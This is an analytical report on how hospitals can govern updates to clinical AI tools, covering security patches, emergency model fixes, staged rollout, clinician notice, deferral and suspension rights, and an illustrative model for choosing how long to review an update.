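If a security patch leaves every output unchanged, clinicians have nothing to relearn, and a notice would be one more message to dismiss. Detailed advance notice could also help attackers by describing the vulnerability before hospitals have the fix.

The hospital's IT staff do need to know, so they can block access in the meantime and plan for any restart. A restart can be dangerous even if the outputs are the same afterwards. FDA's 2026 guidance describes a hypothetical attack that harms many patients by making bedside monitors all restart at once, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. A badly timed patch could cause the same problem.

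A model fix is meant to change outputs, and staff who don't know about it may keep correcting for the old fault. If a dosing tool had been recommending double the correct dose, nurses who had begun to halve its answers would halve correct doses after the fix. Staff are more likely to have started compensating for a fault when the danger is obvious. Emergency model fixes therefore need notice more than most updates do, although they leave the least time to give it.

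The code cleanup at Brigham and Women's Hospital showed why hospitals shouldn't simply take the vendor's word that a patch affects only security. FDA also warned in its 2016 guidance that some security changes, such as a new operating system, can significantly affect other functions.

For a risk score, the vendor or hospital can check whether a patch changes the outputs by running the tool on the same stored cases before and after it. If the outputs are identical for a random sample of 3,000 cases, the tester can be about 95% confident that the patch changes fewer than 1 output in 1,000. The test can be quick because it doesn't require knowing which patients turned out to be ill. Any unexplained difference is a reason to treat the patch as a model fix.

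Text tools are harder to check because a language model may word the same summary differently each time. A tester could run the old version twice to measure how much its summaries vary, then check whether the patched version's summaries differ from the old ones by more than that. Someone would still have to read the summaries to tell whether a change is harmless rewording or leaves out an allergy.

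US rules also make security patches easier to release. FDA typically doesn't need to review routine patches first, and under its 2016 guidance the maker of an urgent one should consider whether the change needs a submission. A significant model fix may be delayed unless FDA has already authorised it in the device's change control plan. Most emergencies are hard to list in advance, but a maker could plan some fixes, such as a new threshold after a change in scanner software. If the fix isn't in the plan, suspending the tool may be much quicker than getting permission to repair it.

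### Limiting the risk of an emergency patch

Notice periods and deferral rights mean little if a vendor can call any fix an emergency. Vendors may be tempted to do this to avoid the wait and the hospital's questions. A narrow definition would require evidence that the problem could seriously harm patients before a normal notice period ended. For a fix that changes outputs, it would also require a reason why switching the tool off or rolling it back wouldn't be enough. A fix to the dosing tool wouldn't qualify at most hospitals, because pharmacists could calculate doses themselves for a few days. A fix for faulty alarms in an intensive care unit might qualify if the unit had too few staff to watch every patient without them.

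One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should declare the emergency and record the evidence and the time. This shouldn't be the developer who wrote the fix, who is likely to be too confident in it. For installed software, the hospital could choose whoever already has the power to suspend a tool. For hosted software, the vendor makes the decision, so the hospital needs a contract that defines an emergency and requires the vendor to explain its decision the same day. The hospital should also track how often each vendor declares an emergency. If a vendor does so for four updates out of ten, the definition is too loose or the software has serious problems.

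The patch should contain the fix and nothing else. A developer correcting the dosing tool's units may have a retrained model almost ready, but if she releases both and doses then look wrong, nobody will know which change caused it. Withholding the output for the affected patients is often a smaller change than correcting it. The 2016 guidance similarly advises that interim protections and fixes for a security hole should not introduce more risk than the hole itself.

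Even a fix that can't wait a day can usually be installed in stages an hour apart. A crash will show up almost immediately in the first stage, but a change in the number of alerts will show up only if that stage includes enough patients. If the first-stage hospitals normally have 50 alerts an hour in total, the count will usually vary by chance between about 36 and 64, so an hour is long enough to detect a fix that unexpectedly halves or doubles it. An hour in a single ward with two alerts an hour would reveal almost nothing about such a change. No group of hospitals could find out within hours whether the alerts were right.

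Releasing a fix in stages leaves the last hospitals with the fault for longer. They can switch the tool off or disconnect it while they wait, and the vendor can put the hospitals at greatest risk in an early stage.

Once a fix that changes outputs is in place, clinicians should see a message beside the next output. For the dosing tool it might read: "Corrected at 14:10 today. Since Monday, doses for patients weighed in pounds have been more than twice too high. If you have been reducing them, stop." The hospital must also find the patients whom staff treated using the faulty outputs, because the message won't reach a doctor who has already sent a patient home.

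A formal safety notice is too slow to replace the message on the screen. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency tells hospitals that receive one to forward it to the relevant people, carry out the measure and reply to the maker if required, and each step takes time. But if the fix causes an outage, the screen may not work. Tully and colleagues found that email and online staff schedules were among the services that failed in July 2024. Each ward therefore needs a phone number or a person who can bring the news.

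A fix installed without review should still be reviewed afterward. A committee that includes clinicians who use the tool could meet within 10 working days, by which time a US maker may have to report the correction to FDA. It would compare outputs from before and after the fix, look for patients who are now worse off, and check which staff have still not seen the message.

Approval for a fix that changes outputs should lapse if the committee hasn't confirmed it by the deadline. The hospital would then suspend the tool, since going back to the faulty version would restore the danger. A security patch should stay in place until a better one is ready, because removing it would bring back the vulnerability. If the committee reverses a fix, clinicians need a new message, particularly those who have just stopped compensating for the old fault.

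The committee should also ask whether the emergency was real. If two days without the tool would have done less harm than the hurried fix, the committee should tell the person who declared the emergency before she has to decide again.

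## How long should review last, and how do the four arrangements affect one another?

Most updates aren't emergencies, so a hospital can choose how long to review one before switching to it. It should stop when another day of review would do patients more harm than good. With the invented numbers below, that happens after about two weeks. The best length depends heavily on how quickly staff would find and stop a bad update in live use. If they could do it in 10 days instead of 40, the best review would last about a day.

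### The same problem with security patches

System administrators have long faced a similar choice. A patch can break a working system if they install it too soon, and attackers can break in if they install it too late. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this choice into a formula. The chance that a patch is faulty falls over time as other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises, at least at first, as attackers learn about the hole and share tools for exploiting it. The administrator should install the patch at the earliest time t when

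chance of a bad patch at t × cost of recovering from it + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in by t × cost of recovering from it

The costs vary between organisations, so no single date suits them all. An organisation that attackers are likely to target, and that can test patches quickly, should install them immediately.

Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* summarises a related model for the company that writes the patch. The model adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking the patch, and finds the release date with the lowest total. Again, the earliest date isn't always the best, because a rushed patch may not have been checked enough.

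Clinical updates differ in two ways. First, other users' experience is less reassuring, because an update can help most hospitals and harm patients at a few, so a hospital needs some evidence of its own. Second, a hospital may be able to switch the service off for a while. Beattie and colleagues leave out this option, arguing that anyone who can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it. That seems too strict for clinical decision support, since a ward can benefit from a sepsis score all year and still manage without it for three days.

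### A simple model of review

The following model is only an illustration. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the update is harmful at this hospital.
- l is the number of extra patients it harms each day if so.
- d is the number of days before live use exposes the problem and staff stop it.
- b is the number of patients a day whom a good update saves from harm.
- s(t) is the chance that t days of review catch a harmful update.

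Catching a harmful update saves l × d patients from harm. Delaying a good one costs b patients a day. The expected value of t days of review, in patients saved from harm, is therefore

p·s(t)·l·d − (1 − p)·b·t

Suppose p = 0.1, l = 0.5, d = 40, b = 0.05 and s(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10). Each day of review then has roughly a 10% chance of catching a harmful update that earlier days missed. With no review, the expected harm from a bad update is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 patients.

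| Days of review | Chance of catching a harmful update | Harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 1.01 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 75% | 1.51 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 95% | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| 44 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.98 | About 0 |
| 60 | 99.8% | 2.00 | 2.70 | −0.70 |

Review is most valuable when the benefit of one more day equals its cost, which gives

t = 10 × ln[p·l·d ÷ (10 × (1 − p) × b)] = 10 × ln(2 ÷ 0.45) = 14.9 days

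If the figure in square brackets is below 1, the hospital should install the update at once. Here, that happens when b is above about 0.22, which means roughly one patient saved every four or five days. A review of more than 44 days is worse than no review, even though it catches almost every harmful update.

(Beattie and colleagues would install at the point where the two risks are equal. The same idea applied to this model gives 12.6 days. Strictly, the total harm is lowest where one risk falls as fast as the other rises, but the difference hardly matters here.)

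Because of the logarithm, doubling p, l or d, or halving b, lengthens the best review by only about 7 days (slightly more for p). A hospital can therefore get a useful answer from rough estimates, unless it is close to the point where it shouldn't review at all.

### Finding faults faster

If staff can find and stop a harmful update in 10 days instead of 40, the expected harm without review falls from 2 patients to 0.5. The best review then lasts about one day and has almost no benefit. Reducing d from 40 to 10 saves 1.5 patients, compared with 0.88 for the best review when d is 40. On these numbers, a hospital that can't do both should work on noticing faults and switching tools off sooner, rather than on review.

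The faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital suggest that whether 10 is a realistic value for d depends on the kind of fault. The extra antiplatelet alerts continued for 19 days, while the lead alerts were missing for 850. With the other numbers unchanged, the best review would last about 8 days for the first kind of fault and 45 days for the second. This is a reason to review an update for longer if it will make alerts rarer.

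The best length of review also depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. The example assumes that they take 10 days on average to find one. If they took 5, the best review would last 11 days and be worth 1.3 patients. If they took 20, it would last 16 days and be worth 0.4. If they took more than 44, the hospital should install the update at once. A hospital with too few staff to test updates shouldn't make up for it by waiting longer, since the delay would harm its patients and give them little protection.

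A real review probably finds some faults quickly and others slowly. Suppose half of all harmful updates change the number of alerts, which reviewers notice after 2 days on average, and the other half only make the tool less accurate, which they notice after 60. The best review then lasts about 6 days. After that, the hospital would do better to install the update and keep measuring the tool's accuracy in live use.

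### What the model leaves out

Reviewers can reject a good update by mistake. If they do this 5% of the time and the next version arrives 90 days later, the expected loss of benefit is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 90, or about 0.2 patients. This is almost a quarter of the value of the two-week review. It wouldn't change the best length much if short and long reviews carry the same risk of a mistaken rejection, but it could make skipping review the better choice when the two options are already close.

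The model also leaves out any harm that occurs after staff stop a harmful update. If they have to work without the tool for 20 days, and the tool normally saves 0.1 patients a day, two more patients come to harm. Including this harm in the case where d is 10 lengthens the best review from 1 day to about 4. A hospital that can return to the old version immediately avoids most of this harm.

Adding up harms can hide who suffers them. Suppose an update saves 0.08 younger patients a day and harms 0.03 patients over 75. The net benefit is 0.05 patients a day, so in the model the update is good and every day of delay is a loss. A hospital could still reasonably refuse the update, or switch it off for the older group.

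Delaying updates can also be unfair. In the childhood diabetes data, Bilionis and colleagues compared the share of high-risk weeks the model caught in different groups. The gap between children of more and less educated caregivers averaged 25 percentage points if nobody updated the model and 17 points with full retraining. The gap between boys and girls was 21 points without updates and 16 with full retraining. But with retraining, the difference in the area under the curve between the two education groups grew from 0.07 to 0.10. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that hospitals should decide case by case how often to update, which seems right given the mixed results.

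The hardest number to estimate is p. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that a modification can always make a model worse, but this shows only that p is above zero. A hospital's own update history doesn't narrow the range much. After 20 harmless updates, p could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), which would justify a review of about 19 days. It could also be below 2.4%, in which case the hospital should install at once. To be 95% confident that p is below 2.4%, the hospital would need about 120 harmless updates in a row, which would take 30 years at four a year. Records from other hospitals would help estimate the risk of faults that affect every hospital, but not the risk of faults that depend on local patients or equipment.

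### How the arrangements affect one another

The ability to suspend a tool quickly can replace much of the review period, because it reduces d. Clinicians still need notice of the change, because someone has to suspect a fault before anyone can suspend the tool, and staff who know what has changed are more likely to suspect one. Notice can also reduce l if it tells clinicians which outputs to check. A notice that halved the harm from a bad update would shorten the best review period from 15 days to 8.

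Suppose a vendor announces an update 30 days ahead and then installs it everywhere. A hospital with no right to defer can use the time to find a fault, but can't keep the update out. If it has the right to suspend the tool, it can switch it off on the first day and work without it until the vendor gives way. If it has neither right, its review protects patients only if the vendor acts on the findings or clinicians learn which outputs to distrust. Meanwhile, the 30-day wait is expected to harm 1.35 patients, because the update is probably a good one.

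Deferral works only while the old version is safe to use. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that a vendor may never release a patch for software it no longer supports. The risk of waiting then rises as attackers learn about the security holes. If b starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.005 a day, the best review length in the example falls from 15 days to about 9. A vendor can also end a deferral by putting an emergency fix only in its newest version. To get the fix, the hospital would have to accept all the changes it was still reviewing.

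Continued support for the old version also makes suspension less disruptive, since staff can go back to that version instead of working with no tool. A contract that ends this support on the day of the update therefore weakens both the right to defer and the right to suspend.

A loose definition of an emergency can let vendors avoid the notice period. Suppose a vendor releases ten updates a year and calls four ordinary ones emergencies. The hospital loses four reviews that would each have saved an average of 0.88 patients, or about 3.5 patients a year. The real loss could be greater, because rushed updates have probably had less testing. If p is 0.2 for those four, the lost reviews would have saved almost 11 patients. A longer notice period gives vendors more reason to call an update an emergency, so a hospital that negotiates a longer period also needs a tighter definition.

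Suspending a tool can delay its repair. Once it is off, clinicians no longer see and report bad outputs, so the vendor has fewer new cases to help it find the cause. The hospital may also feel less urgency because the immediate danger is over. It can keep collecting evidence by running the suspended tool without showing clinicians the outputs, and keep pressure on the vendor by setting a date for it to report back. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, finding the cause of a shift before retraining, and revalidating a tool where warranted before switching it back on. This is good advice, but finding the cause and revalidating take time, and patients go without the tool in the meantime.

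### Fast release or review first?

Someone who favours fast release would start with the harm that old versions do. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, in which performance declined over time in 91%, though it warns that this isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will get worse. Ferrario and Hatherley reject halting updates altogether, because a tool would gradually stop fitting the patients it serves. A vendor with hundreds of customers has also tested the update on far more cases than a single hospital could. Many hospitals don't have the staff for a proper review, so a waiting period would often just leave their patients with a version that the vendor knows is worse.

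The case for review first is that the vendor's tests only show how the update performs on average. A hospital needs to know how it performs with its own scanners and alert threshold, and with clinicians who have learned when to trust the old version. If the update fails to give warnings it should, the harm may go unnoticed for months. Many updates also fix nothing urgent, so waiting a few weeks for them does patients very little harm.

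The two sides differ mainly over three of the quantities in the model. The values below are guesses at what each might say, with l at 0.5 for both:

| Quantity | Fast release | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the update is harmful here (p) | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Days before live use exposes the problem (d) | 10 | 100 |
| Patients saved each day by a good update (b) | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Best review | None | About 41 days |

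If the side that favours fast release accepts the other side's figure for only one of p, d and b, installing at once is still best under the model. If it accepts any two, the best review lasts 18 to 20 days. So evidence that harmful updates are common isn't enough to show that hospitals should wait before installing updates. There would also have to be evidence that faults stay hidden for a long time or that the old version does little harm.

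The hospital can estimate d roughly from how long past faults lasted before someone stopped them. It can estimate b by running both versions on stored records and counting the extra cases the new version catches, although only some of those patients would have come to harm. Since p is so hard to measure, an argument that depends mostly on it is unlikely to be settled.

Releasing the update in stages makes the disagreement less important. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, call the choice between locked models and controlled updates an unresolved trade-off. They describe a path that starts with the vendor's change log and tests. Hospital staff then run an acceptance test, in which they check that data flow correctly from end to end, measure performance on a small local sample, and rehearse how clinicians will read and override the outputs. Next come a limited release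 with closer monitoring and a full release with preset triggers for returning to the old version. Ardic and Dinc present these steps as templates for hospitals to adapt and haven't validated them.

The limited release may do very little net harm. If a fifth of patients get the new version during a 15-day review, a good update saves an expected 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 15 = 0.14 patients who would otherwise have had to wait for it. A bad one harms at most an expected 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.15 patients, and fewer if staff catch it partway through. These effects roughly cancel out, and the hospital also learns how clinicians respond to the new outputs.

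### Matching the arrangements to the change

A hospital can't work through a formula for every update, so it needs a few categories with default rules. Several published schemes sort changes into categories, but for narrower purposes.

US and EU regulators mainly ask whether the maker planned the change in advance and whether it brings a new use or new risks, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. According to Liu and Yu's *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), China's regulator, by contrast, normally treats any change to the algorithm as major, and the maker must submit it for review. Retraining on new data counts as major only if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance. The maker handles minor changes through its own quality system.

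China's test for retraining is a poor guide to what clinicians need to know, because overall performance can stay the same while the errors change. A maker that tests on fewer patients is also less likely to find a statistically significant difference. A new alert threshold involves neither a new algorithm nor new data, so it doesn't clearly fall into either category.

NIST's scheme is about speed. It sets out separate plans for routine patching, emergency patching, emergency mitigation and unpatchable equipment. It comes from general IT, where the main worry is a break-in or an outage, although it allows for delaying a patch when staff need training on new features.

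Ferrario and Hatherley's rule for deciding which updates to announce comes closest to sorting changes by their effect on users. They also list the kinds of change that matter under the EU's AI Act, including new alert thresholds and changes to the procedure for overriding or stopping a system. If an update moves the stop button or changes who can press it, staff need to know before they have to stop the system.

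*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends "proportionate reassessment" after a version change, a new device or a change in workflow, and says hospitals should keep their own record of which version is in use. The table below illustrates one way to make "proportionate" more concrete, but it is not an existing standard.

The hospital should choose the row by running both versions on the same stored cases, as it would to check a security patch. If every output matches, the change belongs in the first row. A change might count as a small recalibration if fewer than 1 case in 100 crosses the alert threshold in either direction, and no more than 3 in 100 do so in any patient group. Any larger change belongs in the third row, even if the vendor calls it minor. So does any change the hospital makes to its own threshold. Text tools have no alert threshold, so clinicians would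 have to judge whether the summaries differ in ways that matter.

The deferral times loosely follow the model. A small recalibration can do less harm each day, so it needs less review. The six-week maximum applies to updates that make alerts less frequent.

| Type of change | Notice | Deferral | Suspension | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security only, same outputs | IT staff beforehand; clinicians only if a restart will interrupt their work | Hours or a few days, to choose a safe time for the restart | Disconnect the tool if an attack begins before the patch is ready | Within a week, check that live outputs and alert numbers haven't changed |
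| Small recalibration | A short message on the day, and a new version number beside the output | About a week, to count alerts | Return to the old version if alerts rise or fall unexpectedly | After a month, compare alerts and errors across patient groups |
| Changed threshold or recommendations | The hospital several weeks ahead; clinicians near the day and at their first new output, with the patients affected and the direction of the change | Two to six weeks, longest if alerts will become rarer | One person on each shift can stop the tool, with the old version as the fallback | Accuracy once there are enough cases, and a check that clinicians know what changed |
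| Urgent safety fix | Beside the next output, with instructions to stop compensating for the old fault | None if the tool has to stay on | Consider this first; if staff can manage without the tool, keep it off while someone checks the fix | Within 10 working days, including whether the emergency was real |
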